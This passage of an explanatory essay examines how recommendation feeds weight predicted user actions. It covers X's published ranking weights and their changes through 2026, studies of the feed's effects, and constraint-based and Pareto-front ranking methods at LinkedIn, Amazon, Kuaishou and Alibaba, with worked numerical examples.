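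X has also added a page called "Under the Hood", where some users can download a summary of the labels X applied to their account and posts over the past month, including some that limit their reach. The summary may be more useful to most people than the weights, because a label can keep a post out of strangers' feeds however high the post scores.

A more basic doubt is whether X runs the code it publishes. Bekavac and Mayer note that outsiders generally cannot confirm this for any company, and several Slashdot commenters suspected that the public version would leave out the settings that matter. Musk promised in July 2026 to let outside reviewers check whether the running system matches the public code, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Such a review would make the weights more credible than another code release would.

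### What has changed since August

X's staff keep adjusting the ranking. In July 2026 the head of product, Nikita Bier, announced a boost for posts by "mutuals", people who follow each other. According to Ammon News' *X just tweaked its algorithm to make it more friendly, less battleground* (2026), Bier said that the ranker had lacked data on mutuals and that replies had come to feel like a battleground full of strangers.

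In October, Musk described better predictions of how long people view a post and whether they read it to the end, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). This was narrower than the change announced in headlines, which said he had changed the algorithm to focus on reading time. X did not explain when the new models would take effect or how much they would count relative to likes and replies. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* covered the announcement as a move away from relying mainly on likes and replies. But a new prediction affects the order of posts only if it has a weight above zero or helps to choose the candidates, so the announcement alone does not establish how much the feed changed.

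The weights changed that autumn. A user named Mick keeps an unofficial record in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, reading each release with the help of the AI model Claude. In that record, the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in early December. The first two steps are increases of exactly 10 percent, which looks more like a manual adjustment by staff than the output of a calculation.

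People who compare a single weight across releases can easily mistake the direction of a change in X's priorities. Between August and December, the penalty for a predicted "not interested" grew, but the weight on a like grew proportionally more, from 0.5 to 0.708. As a result, the penalty fell slightly relative to a like, from 86.4 predicted likes to 78.7. A copied link went from being worth 40 likes to about 28, and a report from offsetting 468 likes to about 331, although their own weights had not changed.

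Mick also found unused parts that X could switch on. The formula included a score for finishing a video, with a weight of zero. Another piece of code would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70 percent if its reposts exceeded 7 percent of its likes, or if people clicked its links unusually often. X calls this pattern "negativity", but a flood warning may also get many reposts relative to its likes.

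Outsiders can propose changes to the code, and Coleman said that X's engineers would consider them. He hoped the algorithm might one day be made "by the public" as well as visible to it. It is not clear whether any outside proposal has altered a weight, and Mick's list of changes does not attribute any to people outside the company. X's staff would have to approve even a popular proposal. A programmer whose proposal they reject can copy the code but, as one Slashdot commenter objected, cannot bring X's users to the copy.

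### What the feed does to its users

Published weights describe what X rewards, but measuring how the feed affects people requires experiments and surveys. Two studies from 2026 give some evidence of those effects.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment with nearly 5,000 active users in the United States. The researchers randomly assigned people to the algorithmic "For You" feed or a chronological feed for seven weeks and asked about their political views. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic one became more engaged and moved somewhat to the right on current issues. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans emphasize, and 7.4 points less likely to have a favourable view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.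 The switch did not significantly change which party they identified with or how much they disliked the other side.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The researchers think this is because the algorithmic feed led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them afterwards, so a chronological feed still showed those accounts. If this is right, a company can't undo a ranking's effect just by changing the weights back, because the new ranking draws on a list of accounts that the old one shaped.

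The experiment compared one whole feed with another, so it doesn't show whether the shift came from the weight on replies, the multipliers for paying authors or the choice of candidate posts. It also tested X's 2023 system, which X has since replaced. The people who moved to the right had previously chosen the chronological feed, and they may differ from the majority who had not. Still, random assignment makes the experiment strong evidence that a feed's ranking can change political opinions within weeks.

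In the second study, published in *PNAS*, Epstein and colleagues (2026) used a list of 19 values to examine whether the feed matches what 715 X users care about. They also looked at the role of replies. Five days after X released its new weights, Stanford HAI published its account of how the feed treats outrage as interest. Replies are a plausible cause, because people answer posts that anger them as well as posts they admire, and a model that predicts only whether someone will reply adds the same points in both cases. Under the 2023 weights, a 10 percent chance that a viewer would send an angry reply added 1.35 to a post's score, while a certain like added only 0.5. The August 2026 weights reduce the first figure to 0.5, which is still as much as a certain like adds.

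A sample of 715 people is large enough to detect a general mismatch but small for comparing many groups of users on 19 values. Neither research team could change X's weights on the live service and observe the result, as X can every day.

### What makes a weight a good one

The angry reply is an example of a general problem that *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) models mathematically. In the model, two producers compete for the top place in one user's feed, and the user would value one producer's item more on reflection. The ranker can't observe that value, so it relies on a weighted sum of predicted behaviours, such as clicks and likes. The user does well when the better item comes first.

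Three properties of a behaviour matter. Value-faithfulness is how much more likely the user is to show the behaviour towards the better item than towards the worse one. It is low for clicks, because people click on good and bad posts alike, and higher for likes. Noisiness is the variance of the prediction, or how much it would change if engineers trained the model on a different sample of data. Strategy-robustness is how hard it is for producers to get more of the behaviour without making a better item.

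Leaving gaming aside, Milli and colleagues prove that the best weights for the user are proportional to

value-faithfulness ÷ variance

Suppose likes have a gap of 0.02 and a variance of 0.0004. Clicks have a gap of 0.01, but the model predicts them more steadily, with a variance of 0.0001. Dividing the gap by the variance gives 50 for likes and 100 for clicks, so clicks should get twice the weight, even though a like is better evidence of what the user values.

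The formula also helps to assess X's reason for its huge weight on reports, which is that a rare event needs a large number to count at all. If a behaviour is a thousand times rarer than a like but separates good posts from bad ones equally well in relative terms, its gap is a thousandth of a like's, or 0.00002. If the typical size of the prediction error also shrinks a thousandfold, the variance shrinks a millionfold, and the best weight is 1,000 times that of a like. But predictions of rare events usually have larger errors relative to their size. If the variance shrinks only a thousandfold, as it would with simple sampling error, the best weight is the same as for a like. X's ratio of 468 lies between these two results, so rarity alone doesn't justify it. To judge the ratio, an outsider would need to know how accurately X predicts reports, which can't be worked out from the weights.

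Milli and colleagues applied their approach to about 70 million web addresses shared on Facebook. The weights that were best for users produced more value than weights that ignored noise. They also reduced misinformation and raised the quality of the websites shown, although the researchers' measure of value included neither aim. These results are encouraging, but they come from existing data, not from a live feed where publishers could respond.

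### Does publication invite gaming?

The standard objection to publishing weights is that people will exploit them. In the model, each producer's effort to attract a behaviour is proportional to the behaviour's weight divided by the difficulty of manipulating it. If begging for copied links is no harder than begging for likes, and copied links have 40 times the weight, producers will put 40 times as much effort into getting them. Malk gave this kind of advice in a thread on the day of the release, telling people that they were invisible because they were still chasing likes.

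In the model, gaming the ranking is equally hard for both producers, so they put the same effort into it and their efforts cancel out. The better item is as likely to rank first as it would be without gaming. Users lose nothing, but the producers waste time and money. On this account, a designer who cares only about users can ignore how easy a behaviour is to game, but one who also cares about producers should favour behaviours that are hard to fake.

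That result gives some support to publishing the weights. If only a few consultants and well-connected publishers know them, their efforts to rank higher don't cancel out, and they gain an advantage over everyone else. Publication gives small accounts the same information. Secrecy also failed to prevent gaming at Facebook, where political parties and publishers used their own traffic to work out what the feed rewarded.

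But two of the model's assumptions are hard to accept for a real feed. Spammers with thousands of automated accounts can produce replies with far less effort than an ordinary user, so efforts will not always cancel. The model also treats the value of each item as fixed, but a writer may drop a careful post and write a provocation because replies count for more, which leaves the reader worse off. The Polish party described this kind of change when it said it had made its posts more negative. The model therefore probably understates how much easily gamed weights harm users, whether or not the weights are public.

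X has responded to gaming by making the weights depend on the post. According to Mick, Grok now labels posts that push people to reply, share or click, and X says that predicted replies stop counting towards a post's rank if it gets the label for replies. A similar check looks for "copy link bait". Mick could not confirm that the final switch was on, because it is not in the public code. If it works, the approach fits the model well, since it removes the reward for manipulation and keeps it for replies that people write unprompted. Its weakness is that it depends on Grok to distinguish bait from legitimate requests, such as a charity asking people to share a missing-person notice.

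Bekavac and Mayer accept that a company has reasons to withhold some things, because fully disclosing moderation rules and safety thresholds would help coordinated groups evade them. This argument is much stronger for a spam filter's threshold than for the weight on a reply. A spammer who knows the threshold can stay just under it, but someone who knows that a reply counts as much as 10 likes still has to get people to reply, and X can make that less effective by giving weight to behaviours that are harder to fake. It seems reasonable to publish the weights and show the spam thresholds only to auditors.

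### What publication adds to legitimacy

Publishing the weights makes a company's statements about its feed testable. When Facebook told a journalist that reactions counted for less than they did, nobody outside the company could show that this was wrong. With X's August weights public, outsiders could disprove a similar statement about replies within minutes. Mick's running record of the weights is close to the public change log that Stray and colleagues discuss, but it lacks the company's reasons. For example, X's releases show that the weight on "not interested" rose four times in about four months, but they give no reason for the increases.

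Publishing weights with their dates could also help settle accusations of favouritism. Commenters on Slashdot argued over figures showing that views of Musk's posts rose 138 percent after he endorsed Donald Trump in July 2024. Some took this as a sign that X had boosted its owner, while others replied that the endorsement was major news and would have drawn attention anyway. X's public code at the time dated from 2023, so neither side could check whether the ranking had changed that month.

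Publishing the weights doesn't settle whether people have reason to accept them, since Musk and X's staff still set them unilaterally, as Facebook's staff do for its feed. A user who thinks the feed over-rewards replies can now see which weight to object to and propose a change, which is more than Facebook's users could do in 2018. But X has no duty to answer, and it has not published any standard by which its engineers would accept or reject a proposed weight. EU law requires large platforms to disclose the main parameters of their feeds, but Bekavac and Mayer stress that X published its code voluntarily. It could stop doing so, as it did with the weights between 2023 and 2026. Users who want a different balance can use browser tools that re-rank the feed, or switch to the chronological timeline.

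## Limits in place of weights at LinkedIn and Amazon

X's code shows the weight on a predicted reply, but not the result that X's staff want from it. Some companies instead set a limit on a result, for instance that job applications may fall by at most 1 percent, and let software find weights that stay within it. LinkedIn has tuned its feed this way, and Amazon has used limits to train its product search.

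### How a limit becomes a weight

Suppose a ranker should maximize one objective, f, while another objective, g, stays at or above a level c. The standard method, named after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, puts both into one expression:

L = f + λ(g − c)

The multiplier λ is zero or more. When g falls short of c, the bracket is negative, and λ determines how heavily the shortfall counts. Multiplying out gives f + λg − λc. The last term is the same for every option, so it doesn't affect which one scores highest. Dropping it leaves f + λg, a weighted sum with weight 1 on f and λ on g.

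To find λ, software can start at zero, where only f counts. If the result already meets the limit, λ stays at zero and the limit has no effect. Otherwise the software raises λ until g reaches c. The person who chose c has therefore also chosen the weight on g, usually without seeing it. The multiplier λ is also the rate at which f falls as c rises.

### One floor, two results

A limit's effect depends heavily on what the limit covers, as the three posts from the earlier example show. Post A scores 0.9 for engagement and 0.2 for trustworthiness, B scores 0.5 on both, and C scores 0.2 for engagement and 0.9 for trustworthiness. The ranker maximizes engagement with a trustworthiness floor of 0.4.

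If every post has to meet the floor, B comes first, which no weighting can achieve.

If only the average over many views has to meet the floor, the ranker can show A most of the time and C often enough to raise the average to the floor. When C gets a share p of the views, average trustworthiness is 0.2 + 0.7p, which reaches 0.4 at p = 2/7. The ranker shows A five times in seven and C twice, for an average engagement of 0.7. Mixing A with B would also meet the floor, but average engagement would be only 0.63.

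This second solution corresponds to λ = 1, as the totals for engagement plus λ times trustworthiness show:

| Post | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.30 |
| B | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| C | 0.65 | 1.10 | 2.00 |

If the weight is below 1, the ranker always picks A and the average misses the floor. If it is above 1, the ranker always picks C and loses more engagement than the floor requires. At exactly 1, A and C tie, so the ranker can mix them. Raising the floor from 0.4 to 0.47 would move another tenth of the views from A to C and cut average engagement from 0.70 to 0.63, a loss of one unit of engagement for each unit added to the floor.

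The floor on the average allows more engagement, but five in seven views go to post A, which is well below 0.4. Showing C to other people doesn't help someone misled by A. A company that announces a "trustworthiness floor" should say whether it applies to each post or only to the average.

### From Yahoo's links to LinkedIn's feed

Web portals used to choose links mainly by how many clicks they would attract. In *Click shaping to optimize multiple objectives* (2011), researchers at Yahoo pointed out that a click only starts a visit, and that the time people then spend and the revenue they bring in also matter. They treated balancing these aims as an optimization problem with limits, and measured the trade-offs under several versions of the problem using data from a real system. *Personalized click shaping through lagrangian duality for online recommendation* (Agarwal, Chen and colleagues,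 2012) used Lagrange multipliers to tailor the choice of links to individual users. This worked better than treating whole groups of users alike.

Deepak Agarwal, who worked on both Yahoo papers, took a similar approach at LinkedIn, a professional network. Agarwal, Basu and colleagues (2018), in *Online Parameter Selection for Web-based Ranking Problems*, describe a feed that mixes updates from contacts with news, advertisements and job recommendations. The ranker scored each item with a weighted sum of predicted actions, and the team tracked three results:

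- viral actions, the share of feed sessions in which a member liked, commented on or shared something
- engaged feed sessions, the share of all sessions in which a member was active on the feed
- job applies, the share of sessions in which a member applied for a recommended job

The software maximized viral actions while letting neither of the other two metrics fall more than 1 percent. LinkedIn considered viral actions its most important feed metric because they led to more visits and revenue. The researchers treated the desired balance as set by business considerations, so their method searched only for the weights.

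The search ran on live traffic, starting with ten settings spread across the possible range. Every hour, the system used the latest results to update its estimate of which weights were likely to be best. When members opened the feed, it drew weights for them from that estimate, so promising settings got more trials. Each member kept the same weights until the next update, so the feed did not change abruptly when someone refreshed the page. The system also tried some settings at random. In one example, it had nearly settled on a setting after 15 rounds, but a random trial then revealed a better region, and the estimate was stable by round 30.

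LinkedIn's software gave each setting a bonus for every limit it met. The bonuses were so large that one could tell from the total how many limits a setting broke, and extra viral actions could not make up for a missed limit.

Agarwal and colleagues compared weights that the software found in 36 hours with the best weights engineers found in seven days of manual tuning. They report that the software's weights gave better trade-offs and that manual tuning was no longer needed. This is good evidence that the software searches faster than people do. The comparison doesn't show much about whether members were better off, because all three metrics count actions LinkedIn wanted them to take.

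A later LinkedIn system is an even clearer example of how a limit can determine a weight. Varela and Li (2020), in *Autotuning for Multi-Objective Optimization on LinkedIn's Feed Ranking*, wanted to maximize "contributions", mostly likes, comments and shares, without getting fewer clicks than the existing model. They protected clicks partly because infrequent visitors tend to read rather than join in. A single click weight controlled the balance between clicks and contributions.

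The engineers found that contributions were too noisy to measure with the traffic they had. But they knew that raising the click weight increased clicks and reduced contributions, so the best weight had to be the one that kept clicks at the old level. They therefore searched for that weight and left contributions out of the calculation. The new search took two days on 5 percent of traffic, while the old process could take five days on 10 percent.

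The final search thus did not use the objective that LinkedIn wanted to maximize. It used only the limit, which was whatever the previous model had delivered. Any earlier mistake about the right number of clicks therefore carried over to the new model. A limit that allows small losses can instead let them accumulate. If engineers measure each version against the one before, ten permitted drops of 1 percent add up to a loss of almost 10 percent.

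### Amazon's product search

Momma, Garakani and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-objective Ranking via Constrained Optimization*, built limits into the training of Amazon's search ranker. The main objective was to rank highly the products that customers went on to buy. The ranker had at least four other objectives, including showing fewer results that don't match the search and more high-quality products.

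The ranker consists of many small decision trees, which the software adds one at a time. Each objective has a cost that measures how badly the current ranking does on it, and each secondary objective has a ceiling on that cost. A ceiling of 0.9 means that the cost must fall by 10 percent from a baseline. After every tree, the software updates each multiplier:

new λ = max(0, old λ + 10 × (cost − ceiling))

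If an objective's cost is 0.95 and its ceiling is 0.9, its multiplier rises by 0.5, and the next tree gives that objective more weight. If the cost later falls to 0.88, the multiplier drops by 0.2. The weights therefore change throughout training, rising for objectives whose costs exceed their ceilings.

Momma and colleagues tested the method on public web search data, aiming to improve five secondary measures while losing no more than 1 percent in relevance. Once they had chosen the ceilings, a single training run succeeded. With ordinary fixed weights, they trained more than 200 models, and only one met every requirement. That model was about as good as the one trained with limits, so the method mainly saved time. On Amazon's own data, three of the secondary objectives improved by 2 to 4 percent and the rest also improved significantly, with no significant effect on purchases. A live test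 gave similar results. *A Survey on E-Commerce Learning to Rank* (2024) left the method out of its comparison because the code is not public.

How the team chose the ceilings matters more for the question of who decides. For each secondary objective, they trained a series of models with different ceilings, compared the trade-offs, and then kept a ceiling that struck a "good balance" with the main objective. Momma and colleagues write that "stakeholders" settle the goals, but they do not mention customers or sellers among them.

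### Kuaishou's learned blends

Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform with about 400 million daily users, first used limits and then moved to models that learn how to combine the objectives. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Short Video Recommendation*, Cai, Zhan and colleagues (2022) maximized watch time while setting minimum levels for interactions such as shares and comments. They gave watch time priority because companies compete for people's limited attention, and thought that the other responses could be "sacrificed mildly". They first trained a separate recommender for each kind of interaction, then trained the main one to stay close to them. Multipliers controlled how close, so in practice they took the place of the minimums. *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation* (Cai, Xue and colleagues, 2023) reports that live tests of this approach increased both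 watch time and interactions.

In 2025 Kuaishou's engineers replaced their hand-written formulas for ranking live streams with Pantheon (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025). Staff had tuned the old formula towards a target that counted accuracy on clicks twice and accuracy on long views five times, numbers that came from expert judgement. Pantheon uses a neural network to produce a single score from information about the user and the item, so the blend can differ from person to person.

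But engineers train the network on a weighted sum of its errors in predicting clicks, long views and other actions. Cao and colleagues note that the ratios of these weights determine which trade-off the network learns. Software searches for good ratios, but people still decide which actions count and what makes one result better than another. The weights have moved from the ranking formula to the training process, where outsiders would find them even harder to see.

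He, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An End-to-End Multi-objective Ensemble Ranking Framework for Video Recommendation*, went further with EMER, which ranks short videos. They acknowledge that no single signal captures whether a user is satisfied, so they made a rule that contains no weights but is still a value judgement. A video that gets several kinds of positive response from a user ranks above one that gets a single kind, which ranks above one that gets none. For example, a video that someone likes and shares ranks above one that leads the same person only to follow its creator.

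EMER is also trained to match the order that each separate prediction would give, and the weights on these objectives adjust automatically. Each weight is the previous model's performance on that objective divided by the current model's. If performance on likes falls from 0.70 to 0.63, the weight rises to 1.11. The weights therefore work like a soft floor on each objective, set at the previous model's performance.

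In live tests against the old formula, EMER increased time in the app by 1.39 percent in one feed and 1.20 percent in another. A version with fixed weights gained slightly more watch time but cut comments by 7.4 percent and shares by 8.1 percent, whereas both rose under the full system, which adjusts the weights automatically. Likes still fell by 0.27 percent in the second feed, but people at Kuaishou decided to deploy EMER anyway.

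The definition of an interaction mattered just as much. Suppose a user has 20 seconds and the ranker can choose between a 20-second video with an expected 0.8 interactions, a 10-second one with 0.7 and a 5-second one with 0.4. Ranking by interactions puts the longest video first and yields 0.8 interactions. Ranking by interactions per second puts the two shorter ones first and yields 1.1. Compared with the old formula, follows fell by 7.9 percent without this correction for time and rose by 0.2 percent with it.

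OneRec, another Kuaishou system, generates recommendations directly instead of scoring a list of candidates. According to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), its training rewards videos that get a high score from a learned blend like Pantheon's, and staff adjust the weights behind that score to favour particular objectives. The engineers also tried rewarding predicted viewing alone. In a test with 32 generated candidates, this increased watch time by 3.17 percent instead of 1.62 percent compared with the older system, but it reduced the number of videos viewed by 9.87 percent instead of 4.18 percent.

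Even OneRec needed an explicit limit. Without extra filtering, it showed more videos from "viral content farms", accounts that mostly repost and clip other people's material. The engineers capped these videos' share and reduced their reward whenever the share exceeded the cap. The videos' exposure fell by 9.59 percent, with little change in watch time. The report calls the cap "optimal" but does not explain how the engineers chose it, and it calls the reward design "still very rudimentary".

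Kuaishou's *OneLive* (2026) uses Pantheon's score instead of fixed weights as the reward for recommending live streams. Also at Kuaishou, Xia, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multi-objective Ranking Ensemble in Recommender System*, trained a blend for live-stream shopping that raised purchases by 2.6 percent. They judge the blend by adding up how well it ranks items for each objective, such as buying, commenting and following. A plain sum weights every objective equally, so splitting "interaction" into likes, comments and follows counts it three times instead of once. This gives whoever writes the list of objectives a lot of influence.

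*Multi-Decoder OneRec* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) brought back direct control through quotas. In offline tests, the system retrieved 512 candidate videos and by default reserved 86 places for long views, 85 for likes, 85 for watch time and 256 for general recommendations. Because the total was fixed, giving one objective more places improved results for that objective but could worsen others. In a week-long test in Brazil, a version with quotas for watch time, shares and new content increased time in the app by 0.37 percent and the measure for new content by 2.09 percent. A quota is easy to understand, but here it guarantees only a place among the candidates, and later stages still determine what people see.

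### Are limits easier to defend in public?

There is a good case for using limits instead of weights. Someone who has never seen the ranking formula can understand "Job applications may not fall by more than 1 percent", but not a weight of 0.3 on job applications. Unlike a weight, the limit also keeps its meaning when engineers change the scale of a prediction. An auditor with access to the results can check whether the company kept to it. Some values are also more like duties than preferences. Most people would find it odd to ask how many extra likes justify one more dangerous medical claim, but they could discuss how many such claims a feed should tolerate.

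However, a floor that expresses a duty still affects how much engagement is lost, and a small change in the floor can sharply increase that loss. If every post in the example must meet a floor of 0.5, B wins with an engagement of 0.5. At 0.51, only C qualifies, and engagement drops to 0.2. Someone who picks 0.51 because it sounds only slightly stricter unknowingly gives up more than half the engagement.

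The choice of what to maximize may matter more than the level of the floor. If the ranker maximizes trustworthiness and keeps average engagement at 0.4 or more, it shows C five times in seven instead of A. Average trustworthiness is then 0.7 instead of 0.4. Both versions have a floor of 0.4 and a multiplier of 1, but once the floor is met, the ranker favors the value it maximizes. LinkedIn and Kuaishou maximized viral actions, contributions or watch time. A company could advertise its floors while saying little about what it maximizes.

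Some sets of limits also cannot be met together. No mix of the three posts averages 0.6 on both objectives, since an even split between A and C gives only 0.55 on each. Amazon's update rule would keep raising the multipliers without satisfying both limits, and LinkedIn's scoring would favour whichever settings broke the fewest limits. In practice someone has to relax a limit, and that person decides which duty to compromise. A public commitment to several minimums should therefore rank them or name who may change them.

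Limits seem easier to justify than weights, provided that the company also publishes what it maximizes and how much each floor reduces that quantity. Its software often calculates this reduction already, as λ, but λ measures it only near the current floor. People still deciding between floors of 0.4 and 0.6 need to see the results at both levels.

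## Mapping the trade-offs before choosing, at Alibaba and Meta

People choosing between very different limits or weights need to see the possible results, ideally the whole Pareto front. Researchers at Alibaba and Amazon have built rankers using methods that find points on the front. A team at Meta has worked on the next step, finding out which point a decision-maker prefers.

### How to find the front

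The simplest method is to try many settings and keep only the Pareto-optimal ones. Paparella, Di Palma and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Potential of Recommender Systems through Multi-Objective Metrics*, did this for five recommendation algorithms. They trained each with 32 settings on data about music, books and films, and scored the results on accuracy, novelty and diversity. On the music data, 15 of the 32 settings were Pareto-optimal for the algorithm EASE, but only 2 were for LightGCN. An engineer who picked a LightGCN setting at random would almost certainly have missed another that was better on at least one measure and no worse on the others.

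The surviving settings were compared only with others that were tried, so a better one may exist. Varying the weights of a weighted sum also never finds B, the balanced post in the earlier example.

Chebyshev scalarization can find B. It starts from an ideal point that combines the best available score on each objective, here 0.9 for engagement and 0.9 for trustworthiness. No post reaches it. For each post, the software multiplies every shortfall from the ideal by a weight and keeps only the largest result. The post with the smallest result wins. With equal weights of 1, the numbers are:

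| Post | Engagement shortfall | Trustworthiness shortfall | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |

A's high engagement makes up for its poor trustworthiness in a weighted sum, but not here, where only the largest shortfall counts. On a graph, options with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and a line moving in from the ideal point always touches A or C before B, which sits in a dent. Options with the same largest shortfall form a right-angled corner, which fits into the dent. If engagement has weight r and trustworthiness has weight 1 − r, C wins when r is below 0.36, B wins when it is between 0.36 and 0.64, and A wins when it is above 0.64.

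However, the method ignores everything except the largest shortfall. A post with an engagement of 0.5 and a trustworthiness of 0.6 would only tie with B, although it is better than B on one objective and equal on the other. The software therefore needs a tie-breaker.

Gradient methods suit models with too many adjustable settings to try every combination. The software finds the small change to the settings that would improve each objective fastest, then looks for a blend of those changes that improves every objective. Suppose an online shop's ranker has two settings. Raising the first by 1 adds 2 units of sales but loses 1 unit of clicks. Raising the second by 1 adds 1 unit of clicks and doesn't affect sales. The fastest direction is then (2, 0) for sales and (−1, 1) for clicks.

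| Weight on the sales direction | Change to the two settings | Effect on sales | Effect on clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | +0.2, +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| 0.5 | +0.5, +0.5 | +1.0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | +0.8, +0.4 | +1.6 | −0.4 |

The standard method chooses the blend that moves the settings the shortest distance, which here has a weight of 0.4 on sales. If that distance is above zero, a small enough step in this direction improves every objective. If it is zero, no small change can improve them all, and the search stops. A large change might still improve them all, so the stopping point is not always on the front. The stopping point also depends on the starting point, so engineers need another way to get a particular trade-off.

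### Alibaba's ranker for sales and clicks

In *A Pareto-Efficient Algorithm for Multiple Objective Optimization in E-Commerce Recommendation* (2019), Lin and colleagues applied a gradient method to product recommendations at the Chinese shopping company Alibaba, aiming to raise both the total value of sales and the share of displayed products that people click. They gave sales priority but warned that sacrificing too many clicks could eventually cause a severe drop in daily users. A week of platform data showed that the two measures did not always rise and fall together, so the best ranking for one could be poor for the other.

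The ranker learns by reducing a weighted sum of two errors, one for sales and one for clicks, with weights that add up to 1. The software chooses the weights by looking for a change that reduces both errors, within any bounds staff set. It first relaxes the bounds and calculates exact weights with a formula, then adjusts them to fit the bounds.

The bounds can determine the result. In the shop example, the software would choose a weight of 0.4 on sales. If staff require at least 0.5, clicks stop improving, and if they require at least 0.6, clicks fall.

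Engineers draw the front by running the training repeatedly with evenly spaced bounds. The company can then use a fairness metric to select a "fair" point. Alternatively, it can skip the front and run the training once with bounds it considers suitable. Since both objectives are company metrics, "fair" here describes a balance between sales and clicks, not between people. Lin and colleagues report that the method significantly outperformed its competitors in offline and live tests and came close to Pareto-optimal results. These results are a good reason to use the method instead of setting weights by hand, but they don't establish how many clicks a sale is worth.

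An e-commerce platform's priorities can change within weeks, even though its shoppers may want the same things throughout. According to *Enhancing E-Commerce Recommender System Adaptability with Online Deep Controllable Learning-to-Rank*, platforms typically prioritize cart additions before a sales campaign, sales value during it, and clicks immediately afterwards.

### A newer Alibaba system

Many shops still use simpler formulas. *A Generative Re-ranking Model for List-level Multi-objective Optimization at Taobao* (2025) gives one that multiplies click rate, purchase rate and price, each raised to a power that staff choose by hand. In August 2026, Zhang, Dong and colleagues at Alibaba's Taobao and Tmall group described a search ranker that learns weights for each request instead (*DCEO*).

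The system combines 17 predictions, such as the chance of a click or of a click leading to a purchase worth more than 1,000. One model chooses the weights for each search. During training, a second model estimates how much a user's spending over four days would rise if the combined score rose by 5 percent, and the first model learns to maximize that rise. The ranker then adds the combined score to its existing formula, whose weights do not change.

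In a 41-day live test against a standard prediction of sales value, the system increased sales value and clicks by 0.36 percent each and the number of purchases by 0.12 percent. It doesn't draw a front. Instead, someone chooses a final target and the software works out the weights that serve it. The researchers trained the system on four different targets, and the average weights changed a great deal:

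| Target over four days | Weight on a click | Weight on a click leading to a purchase above 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 0.999 | 0 |
| Purchases | 0.531 | 0 |
| Sales value | 0.404 | 0.205 |
| Purchases + 0.1 × sales value | 0.407 | 0.187 |

The last target is a weighted sum that gives each purchase a weight of 1 and each unit of currency in sales a weight of 0.1, so one purchase counts as much as 10 units of sales. The software can find thousands of weights for individual searches, but it can't find the 0.1 in its own target. The target's time span matters too, since the weight on a click was only 0.331 when the target was sales value over a single day. Zhang and colleagues recognize that people have to oversee the choice of target and consider everyone it affects, and that the system may change how often shoppers see different merchants. All 17 predictions concern clicks, carts or spending,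 so the effect on merchants would have to be accounted for in the target or in separate checks.

### Amazon's ways of asking for a trade-off

Amazon's product search also has to reconcile different ideas of a good result, because the products people are likely to buy are not always the best ones. *Multi-Label Learning to Rank through Multi-Objective Optimization* (Mahapatra, Dong and colleagues, 2023) argues that engineers need a way to specify the trade-off they want, as well as a map of the whole Pareto front, because a shopper sees only one list.

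The right method depends on what the engineers know. If they can say how much each objective contributes to total value, they can use a weighted sum. If they know only the proportion they want between the objectives, a Chebyshev method fits better. It gives a weight to each objective's loss, which measures how badly the ranking does on that objective, and generally ends where the weighted losses are equal. With weights of 2 and 1, the first loss would then be half as large as the second. Engineers who already have a ranker in use can search the front around it for a better one, and those with firm requirements can set limits, as an earlier Amazon team did.

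Chebyshev training tends to swing back and forth between objectives, because at each step it works only on the one with the largest weighted loss. Mahapatra and colleagues found similar swings with most of the methods they tried. Adding a smoothing technique significantly improved their results on four public datasets and one from online shopping. One of the methods went into production. Another Amazon paper, *Querywise Fair Learning to Rank through Multi-Objective Optimization*, reports that methods from the Chebyshev family beat weighted sums on three real datasets when the ranking also had to be fair. Reaching points in a dent therefore seems to matter in practice as well as in small examples. Amazon researchers have since built a general library for such training, *MO-LightGBM*.

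### Choosing a point by formula

In *Post-hoc Selection of Pareto-Optimal Solutions in Search and Recommendation* (2023), Paparella, Anelli and colleagues write that they know of no well-recognized method in their field for choosing a point on the Pareto front, and that many papers don't explain their choice. They compare formulas for cases where nobody knows how to weigh the objectives, and suggest that mathematical methods can be "consistent, objective, and impartial".

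The formulas are consistent in that each gives the same answer every time, but they disagree with one another about the three posts:

- **Distance from the ideal.** B is 0.57 from the ideal point in a straight line, while A and C are both 0.70 away, so B wins.
- **Hypervolume.** This formula measures the rectangle between an option and a reference point that stands for a bad result. Measured from zero on both objectives, B's rectangle has an area of 0.25 and the other two have 0.18, so B wins again.
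- **Knee point.** This formula looks for the sharpest outward bend in the front, where a small further gain on one objective would cost a lot on another. One version tries many evenly spread weightings and picks the option that wins most often. B never wins, so A and C tie.

*A Multi-objective Optimization Framework for Multi-stakeholder Fairness-aware Recommendation*, which balances accuracy with fairness to consumers and producers, uses a "least misery" rule. In its usual form, this rule picks the option whose lowest score is highest. B would win, because its lowest score is 0.5 and the others' is 0.2. A designer who knew these results could choose the formula that picks the post they prefer.

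The scale of each score also matters, because it affects how much each value counts even if nobody has explicitly set weights. If an analyst rates trustworthiness from 0 to 2 instead of from 0 to 1, every shortfall in trustworthiness doubles. B is then 0.89 from the ideal and C is still 0.70 away, so C wins. If the analyst doubles the engagement scale instead, A wins.

Hypervolume avoids this problem, because stretching a scale enlarges every rectangle by the same factor. But the result depends on the reference point, and choosing it involves a value judgement about the lowest acceptable trustworthiness. If the analyst sets that minimum at 0.3, A is excluded and C wins, with an area of 0.12 to B's 0.10.

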